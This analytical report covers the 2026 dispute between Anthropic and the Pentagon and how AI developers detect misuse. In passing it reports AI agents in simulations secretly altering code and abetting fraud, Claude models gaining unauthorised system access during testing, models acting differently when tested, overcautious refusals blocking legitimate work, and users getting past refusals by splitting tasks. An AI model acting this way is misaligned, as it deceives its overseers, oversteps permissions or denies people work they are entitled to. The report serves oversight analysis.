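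Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans mainly on the basis of Claude's capabilities and limits. According to emails in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

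Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and that many others had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

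Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth made it formal on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

### The fear of a supplier with its hand on the switch

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

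Anthropic answered that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Judge Lin accepted this and found nothing in the department's records that explained how such interference would work.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

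Michael's objection is still understandable, because a commander who needed an exception would have had to wait for a private company's answer and probably reveal something about the planned operation. The call would have been one of the few ways Anthropic could learn about a sensitive use before it happened.

The department's argument changed as the case went on. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. In its later filings, the department argued that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it.

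This later argument does not require Anthropic to see or change anything on a classified network. It also has some merit, because testers can try only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

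But every large model is opaque in this way. The department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to treat the company differently was distrust.

### The question to a contractor

Michael's memorandum ended by complaining that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the company's terms with the department's prime contractor clearly permitted. In his declaration of 17 March, he added that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor that supports the department's operations.

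It is unknown whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, which the department does not dispute.

Anthropic has none of the prompts, so it could not have settled the matter from its own records. Asking someone in the supply chain was one of its few options. The comment then reached the department, where Michael cited it as further proof of Anthropic's "hostile posture".

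It is unclear how much the question contributed to the designation. Michael listed it alongside the contract terms, the supposed approval role and Anthropic's statements to the press. Judge Lin concluded that the government was mainly punishing the company for criticising it in public. She described the question as a single incident, noted that Anthropic took no further action after it, and wrote that asking probing questions does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

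The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what appears to be the same episode. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He wrote that the dispute had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed, and he counted this among the reasons for the exclusion.

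A developer therefore takes a commercial risk by asking a contractor how a military customer used its model, even if it never tries to stop the use. This gives developers that want to keep their defence business a reason to ask fewer questions. The effect matters most on networks where they have no other source of information.

### How the California court dealt with access and trust

The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term.

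After the department stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a running system, she found that its only remaining argument was about "trust". The department had not given any specific reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She wrote that many suppliers of military software could hide something harmful in an update, so that possibility did not set Anthropic apart.

The government's behaviour also made her doubt that it was afraid. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its most capable model at the time.

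Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had not followed the statute's procedures, for instance by failing to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

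The second case depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly than the other statute. It covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for excluding Claude. He first cited the restrictions that Anthropic acknowledges training into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. For example, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution.

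This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic seeing prompts or controlling a deployed model. A restriction that a developer trains into a model remains when the model runs on a classified network, and can block a task there without the developer ever finding out. The majority could therefore accept everything Ramasamy said about access and still find a risk.

The refusals are weaker evidence about Claude Gov than they may appear, because the best-documented case, at the CDC, involved commercial Claude. Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC blamed Anthropic for malice or negligence, or that it disliked how the company resolved the problem. The case does show that safety training can get in the way of legitimate government work.

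Katsas and Rao had raised concerns about the model's unpredictability at the hearing in May. Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority also decided that a supplier's motive does not matter. It said "manipulate" can simply mean to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. It looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and criticises the ruling.

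The best argument for the majority's approach is that losing a tool during an operation harms a military unit equally whether the supplier acted from malice or from principle. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology may create an operational risk without intending sabotage. The institute backed the department in the D.C. Circuit.

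According to CCIA, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the statute's wording and history show Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

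Henderson's warning also applies to monitoring. A developer that only receives risk scores restricts nothing. But if its contract also let it suspend service over a high score, the department could use the majority's reasoning to call that right a supply chain risk. The ruling does not settle this, but a cautious developer's lawyers would have to consider it.

The courts also disagreed about the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that doing so did not violate the company's freedom of speech. It also found that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough for due process.

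### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

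In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court may see this one differently because it concerns military procurement.

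Until the court acts, the panel's decision leaves the department free to exclude Claude under the 2018 act, despite Anthropic's victory in California. It is unclear how much of the department still uses Claude Gov. In March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, but in late August Judge Lin was still referring to Anthropic tools "currently in use".

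### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The agreement covers classified systems and, according to OpenAI, gives the company a continuing role in monitoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several contract clauses and adds a longer description in the company's own words. The clauses deserve more weight than the description because only they show what the department has agreed to in writing.

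The table separates them. "None" means that the published clauses do not cover the point, though the full contract might.

| Subject | Published contract clauses | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | OpenAI has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
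| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies | Defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement |
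| Where the model runs | None | Only in the cloud, never on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | None | OpenAI runs the "safety stack" and can update its classifiers |
| OpenAI's staff | None | Cleared engineers assist the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Breach of contract | None | OpenAI could end the agreement |

OpenAI and the department added the clause on domestic surveillance on 2 March, three days after the deal. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities. The new wording is stronger and covers data that the government buys from companies. But it applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance, so anyone judging whether the clause had been breached would have to know the user's purpose as well as the text of the prompt.

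OpenAI also says that today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons will continue to bind the department even if the government later weakens them. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere they refer to what "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires without giving a date.

### Could OpenAI see more than Anthropic?

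OpenAI says it can see enough on a classified network to "independently verify" that the department respects its red lines, partly by running classifiers. Cloud hosting makes this practical because a classifier can run on the same servers as the model and examine requests as they arrive. If the department installed the model on a drone, OpenAI might have no way to check what it did.

This would not require any text to leave the classified network. OpenAI employees with clearance could read alerts inside the network, and might be able to look at the prompts behind them if the department agreed that they needed to know. Colleagues without clearance would still see nothing, so the people who investigate misuse by ordinary customers might never hear of a case.

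OpenAI's description leaves out many details, including whether the company's cleared staff receive every alert, whether they may read prompts and outputs, and what they can do if the department refuses to discuss a suspicious case. Keeping researchers "in the loop" might mean that they review flagged requests, or only that they advise on how to improve the system. The description dates from the beginning of the agreement, when much of this was still a plan.

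In an internal memo on the day of the deal, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused both of lying in their public messaging. The Information published the memo on 4 March, and the government later used the article against Anthropic in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

OpenAI's account answered Anthropic's public argument that the department's terms could not protect the red lines. It was not a response to that phrase, because OpenAI published it before the memorandum became public. OpenAI said its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because it combined contract terms with cloud-only hosting, its own safety software and cleared staff. It said other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work.

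That criticism fits Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its policy on Claude Gov. The clauses OpenAI has published give it no right to run classifiers, place staff on the network or receive alerts. But Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing. The available evidence does not show whether OpenAI's checks work, and finding out would require records of their use on the network.

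Access alone can't easily explain why the two companies had different experiences with the department. The department feared that Anthropic could change Claude during an operation, which Anthropic cannot do. OpenAI says it fully controls the safety software around its models and can update it, which would give it more continuing influence over a deployed system than Anthropic had. But OpenAI had also accepted the term "all lawful purposes". If OpenAI's account is right, the department seems to have been willing to let a supplier monitor how it used a model once the supplier had agreed to that term.

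### Google, xAI and other developers

OpenAI's terms may not apply to other AI companies. OpenAI asked the department to offer them the same terms but did not report whether any had accepted. Hegseth's January policy requires an "any lawful use" clause in the department's contracts with Google, xAI and every other AI supplier. The policy does not establish whether those companies can run classifiers on a classified network, read the results or send cleared staff to investigate.

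If Google hosts its own Gemini models for a classified customer, its cleared cloud staff might have some access to the system even if the people who develop Gemini have none.

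## Can a developer detect misuse of a model it cannot observe?

A developer that receives no prompts, risk scores or alerts from a government system cannot detect most misuse by itself. Before delivery, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can supply classifiers for the host to run. If someone gets past those safeguards, the developer depends on records and people on the government's side to find out. How likely those people are to help depends on who is responsible for the misuse.

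### An employee, an agency or the model itself

The most ordinary case is a person misusing an agency's account. An employee might use an approved assistant to gather information on a former partner, or an intruder with a stolen password might use the assistant to search internal documents. The agency, the host and the developer would all want to catch this. The agency has the best chance because it knows who logged in, what that person's job is and whether the request fits an assigned task. The host might notice a jump in traffic but would struggle to tell whether an intruder or a busy office caused it.

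Attackers can use stolen access for weeks, even on commercial services. Requests made with a stolen API key, a code that lets software call the model, arrive under the rightful owner's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys.

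An agency's managers might also approve a use of the model that the developer's usage policy forbids. The people who hold the logs would then have a reason not to tell the developer. The integrator and the host might notice, but both want to keep the agency's business. The developer would otherwise have to learn of the misuse from employees who object, journalists or lawsuits. Inspectors and legislators would also want to find the misuse if it is illegal, but the developer may be the only party with an interest in finding legal uses that break its policy.

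Anthropic has caught people working for governments on the service it runs itself. In one case, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes reports on individual phone numbers. Anthropic could describe the system in detail because it had the consultant's conversations. It banned the account, but the system ran in Mali on local models, so the ban did not shut it down. If the consultant had used Claude through a host that shared nothing with Anthropic, the company might never have learned about the project.

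Sometimes the user does nothing wrong and the model causes the harm, which is mainly a danger when the model works as an agent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested leading models as agents in simulations and observed them secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later results. The simulations don't show how often models do this in real work.

Everyone involved should want to find a model that behaves this way, although an agency might prefer to keep the discovery private. The evidence is usually in what the agent did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran, and the original request may look harmless. The agency or integrator has records of those actions if it kept them, but the developer is more likely to recognise the warning signs because it studied the model during training.

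Developers can miss such behaviour even when they have the records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The AI commentator thezvi (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not noticed the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, and doubted its assurance that monitoring would reveal a model out of control.

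That criticism is fair, but Anthropic could review the runs only because records of them still existed. An agency that discards its agents' logs could not do the same. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its own use of advanced agents, but this change does not cover agents on a government network.

### How developers find misuse

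A classifier that judges one prompt at a time will not catch misuse in which every prompt looks innocent. For example, a China-based company used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that the company advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

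A Moscow procurement manager's requests for price quotes and supplier lists were each routine, but together they showed an effort to get around European trade controls.

Stored records also let investigators search for things they did not know to look for earlier. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped with weapons. An agency could run a similar search if it had kept its logs. Under zero data retention, the host has no records to search, so the agency's logs may be the only copy.

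Investigators also need to connect accounts and sessions. Shared hosting let Anthropic trace about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account and then to a French advertising agency. In a government deployment, requests may reach the host under one shared key. The agency can link those requests to named employees, but only for its own staff. If an intruder used accounts at three agencies, each might see too little to become suspicious.

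Even a developer with full access to its own service sees only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity seldom stays on one platform.

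Tips from other developers and outside groups partly make up for what a developer cannot see. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found a related campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya on its own service. Another investigation began when All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

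A tip about misuse is useful to Anthropic because the company can check it against the account's conversations. On a classified network, outsiders would rarely see anything to report, and a developer that did receive a tip would have no logs to check. It would have to ask the agency or a contractor, and risk the kind of reaction Anthropic got when it asked about a military operation.

Finally, a person has to decide what the evidence means. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily. Such work can help vaccine developers, but according to the application it would be done at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further. They traced the request to a platform that served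 dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

The events that followed are some of the closest public evidence on how a developer copes when it can see only part of how its model is used. The platform had been using a zero-retention service, which hid the content of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and scientists kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic could still learn about the operation from accounts outside the zero-retention service, but it might have no such accounts if the misuse were on a classified network.

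Companies choose which cases to publish in their threat reports. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, and it cannot count the misuse it never found. The reports therefore show how successful investigations work, but not how much misuse a developer catches on its own service.

### How many flags would be real?

An example with invented figures shows why a classifier's flags need review. Suppose the employees of a large department send one million prompts a day, and 10 of them are abusive. A classifier catches 95% of the abusive prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

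- Correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total flags: about 1,010
- Share of flags that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.94%

The classifier is rarely wrong about a prompt, but more than 99 in 100 of its flags are false alarms because harmless prompts outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to one. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, one day's flags would take 84 hours to review, or a full working day for ten or eleven people. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would cut the number of flags to about 110 a day, but more than nine in ten would still be false alarms.

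The developer could learn almost nothing about misuse from the daily total of flags. Even if no one misused the model, the classifier would raise about 1,000 flags a day, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 30, so the developer would not notice the effect of ten abusive prompts.

Linking related prompts helps much more. Suppose the million prompts come from 20,000 employees who send 50 each, and one employee wrote all 10 abusive prompts. If false alarms were spread at random, an innocent employee would be flagged about once every 20 days, and on most days no innocent employee would be flagged three or more times. The abuser would usually be flagged nine or ten times. A reviewer who looked only at employees with three or more flags in a day would have one or two cases to check instead of 1,010 flags.

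Real false alarms, however, depend partly on a person's work. An analyst who studies arms smuggling could set off the classifier many times a day, while a colleague who makes one improper search might set it off only once. Someone at the agency who knows what the analysts' jobs involve should therefore review the alerts.

When Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its programme for customer-held monitoring data, it found that a human reviewer still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Many customers told Anthropic that this reviewer had to be one of their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see their information. An agency with classified data would probably have the same requirement.

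The design also makes the customer responsible for reviewing the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says "the alert queue is now yours to staff". An agency that turned on the classifiers but hired nobody to read the alerts would gain little beyond a record for later investigations.

### What still works when the developer sees nothing

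A model's trained refusals stay with it wherever it runs, but they work best against openly harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude's safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks.

Claude also refused when two Iranian security units directly asked it to profile people, but it often helped them build surveillance software. In China, it refused to write a police report on suppressing unrest, then complied after further prompting and named 10 private citizens as targets for control.

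These users had commercial Claude, and Claude Gov presumably refuses less. Anthropic also gets no lead from a Claude Gov refusal, whereas a blocked request on its own service can start an investigation, as it did in the chikungunya case.

Classifiers that the host runs alongside the model can add another layer of protection. On Anthropic's own service, a researcher who was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals got help only from weaker models because classifiers blocked this type of work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged most of that help to be clerical.

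The classifiers did not stop two other researchers, who were redesigning venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but this was new research that could lead to either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to verified users. Government agencies may find verification easier, since they already know who their employees are and what they work on.

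A host also has to keep the classifiers running. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that 133 million conversations with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It considered real harm very unlikely, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed, and it raised its estimate of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic overlooked the missing filters on its own feedback platforms, so it has little chance of noticing missing filters on a network it cannot enter.

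Stronger filters would also block more legitimate government work. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* tells public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. Models may refuse to help police analysts who read threats or health workers who summarise notes from a crisis. AWS advises customers to check whether the developer's policy permits their work and then test several models on realistic examples, measuring how often each refuses.

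That advice is sensible for a customer choosing a product, but it could weaken safety. An agency that compares models by how often they complete its tasks will tend to choose the one that refuses least. If the agency tests only legitimate requests, it won't learn whether that model also helps with dangerous ones.

The Defense Department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before delivery, but such testing can miss faults that appear only in unfamiliar conditions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, illustrates the problem with a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the program learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right.

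A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Thezvi argues that this could undermine safety assessments more than Anthropic acknowledges, particularly if the model is dangerous. Anthropic (2025) says it combined test results with other evidence, including monitoring data, when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4. A developer can't add such data from a government system it doesn't see. Because testing examines only the model, it also can't detect later misuse by an employee or agency.

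### Can the government watch itself?

One could argue that the government doesn't need a private company to police it. Its own investigators can hold clearances, read the logs and question employees under legal authority. Unlike a company's safety team, they also answer, at least indirectly, to elected officials.

This reply is convincing for misuse by employees. Since 2011, agencies with classified networks have had to run insider-threat programmes, which watch for staff who steal or misuse information. These programmes can combine a person's computer activity with personnel and security records, while a developer would see only the prompts. The programmes still need access to the model's logs and someone who can interpret them, because an ordinary security tool might record only that the employee opened an approved application.

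The table sets out who in government could check the use of AI.

| Overseer | What it checks | National security limits | How a developer might learn of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat staff | Employees who misuse systems or information | These programmes focus on classified networks | Only if the agency decides to tell it |
| Agency chief AI officer | Compliance with federal AI rules, including those for high-impact AI | The main civilian rules exclude national security systems | Through contract managers, if they pass it on |
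| Inspector general | Waste, fraud, abuse and illegal conduct | The defense secretary can halt some inquiries into operations or intelligence, and Congress must receive notice | From a public report; classified findings may stay secret |
| Congress | Whatever a committee chooses to examine | Only some members and staff can see classified programmes | From a hearing, a letter or a public report |

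The White House budget office set the rules on high-impact AI in an April 2025 memorandum. The rules cover AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them afterwards and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use.

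These rules would help most with a model that makes harmful errors in civilian work. They do not cover AI in national security systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that such systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, where developers can also see the least. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued separate rules for national security AI that banned some uses and required agencies to keep track of risky ones. It is unclear how much of those rules agencies still follow.

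An inspector general is better suited than a developer to finding out whether an agency has broken the law. Inspectors can obtain documents and talk to whistleblowers, but they usually investigate selected programmes after the fact and do not watch prompts as they arrive. Their independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

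Government oversight is least likely to catch use that is legal but breaks the developer's policy, as some bulk surveillance could. An inspector general enforces the law and the agency's own rules, and has no particular reason to enforce a supplier's terms. The agency's lawyers could correctly approve the use, and the inspector general could correctly find nothing illegal, without the developer learning that its contract had been breached.

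Congress can ask broader questions, including whether the law should permit such surveillance at all. But it needs to know what to ask, and it depends on whoever holds the evidence for answers. After Claude broke into real systems during testing, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether the three known incidents were the only ones and how a model had tried to obtain money. The office complained in its letter that the company had not answered fully. If the same thing happened on a military network, the Defense Department would hold the records, and a committee might have to ask its questions in secret.

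These overseers could also miss a harmful action by the model itself. An insider-threat team might clear the employee, and an inspector general might find no fraud, without either asking whether the model had a defect. The developer could compare the behaviour with reports from other customers and perhaps recognise a fault that affects all of them, but none of these oversight arrangements gives the agency a general duty to tell the developer.

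## Can incident reporting work when the developer never learns of the incident?

AI incident reporting laws require the developer to report incidents, and the time limit usually starts when the developer learns of the incident. This works if the developer runs the model itself. But when other companies run it for an agency, the agency, the integrator and the host can all know about an incident that the developer never learns of, so the time limit never starts.

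The main reporting rules are two state laws, the European Union's AI Act and a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. Of the state laws, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Defence contractors also have an older duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

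| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Limits for government use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developer to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Lawful federal activity is not a "catastrophic risk"; the law yields to conflicting federal contracts with the developer |
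| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Developer to a new office in the state Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | Lawful federal activity is not a "catastrophic risk" |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Under the code, the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
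| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | An incident affecting the handling of government data | Contractor to the agency's contracting officer | 72 hours, then daily updates | The contractor discovers the incident | Written for government contracts |
| GSA clause, final text | A material violation of the clause | Contractor to the contracting officer | 72 hours | The violation, or possibly its discovery | Written for government contracts |

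Both state laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Which incidents the state laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for somebody else to use, so the duties also cover a model that runs only on another company's servers. The operations used in a model's original training still count towards the threshold when the model is modified, so a special government version of a very large model would normally qualify.

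A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control.
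- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

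Much of what could go wrong in an agency falls below these thresholds. A model that wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit, or leaks a confidential file, might not injure anyone or cause a billion dollars of damage.

Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that requires no actual harm, but the definition fits government systems badly because the model has to subvert the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer". Anthropic has no monitoring of its own on the Defense Department's networks that Claude could subvert. If Claude deceived the department's monitors there, Anthropic might have nothing to report under the literal wording, although engineers would be just as worried about the model.

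The exclusion removes lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, but a death caused by loss of control is a separate kind of incident. A developer might therefore have to report such a death even if the agency had acted lawfully throughout. Misuse by a rogue employee would probably not count as lawful federal activity, so the exclusion would not apply to it.

California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This exception does not cover a confidentiality term in a contract between an agency and an integrator, because the developer is not a party to that contract. New York's exceptions cover universities and a state research consortium, but not federal contracts. Federal secrecy law would still prevent a developer from sending classified details to either state.

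Neither law is secure. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT expects these two to be prime targets. Both states can also accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of their own. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had not released the text of its new federal framework for AI models by mid-October. The public therefore doesn't know whether the framework includes any duty to report incidents.

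### The European rules

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers a year later.

The act requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds reporting deadlines for developers that sign it: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

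These rules will seldom help with a US agency's incident. The act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security, and it is doubtful whether it covers harm that a civilian agency's system causes entirely within the United States. The rules are more useful for comparison, because they do more than the American laws to make developers look for incidents.

### The GSA clause leaves out a developer that handles no data

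The GSA clause is the rule closest to everyday federal purchasing, and GSA changed it considerably in 2026. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered any contract for AI capabilities. In June, GSA asked for comments on a narrower draft about government data in large language models.

That draft would have applied to developers directly. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote that its requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no part in the main contract. The draft also required reporting data incidents within 72 hours of discovery, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

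GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it use the clause before a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The requirements now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

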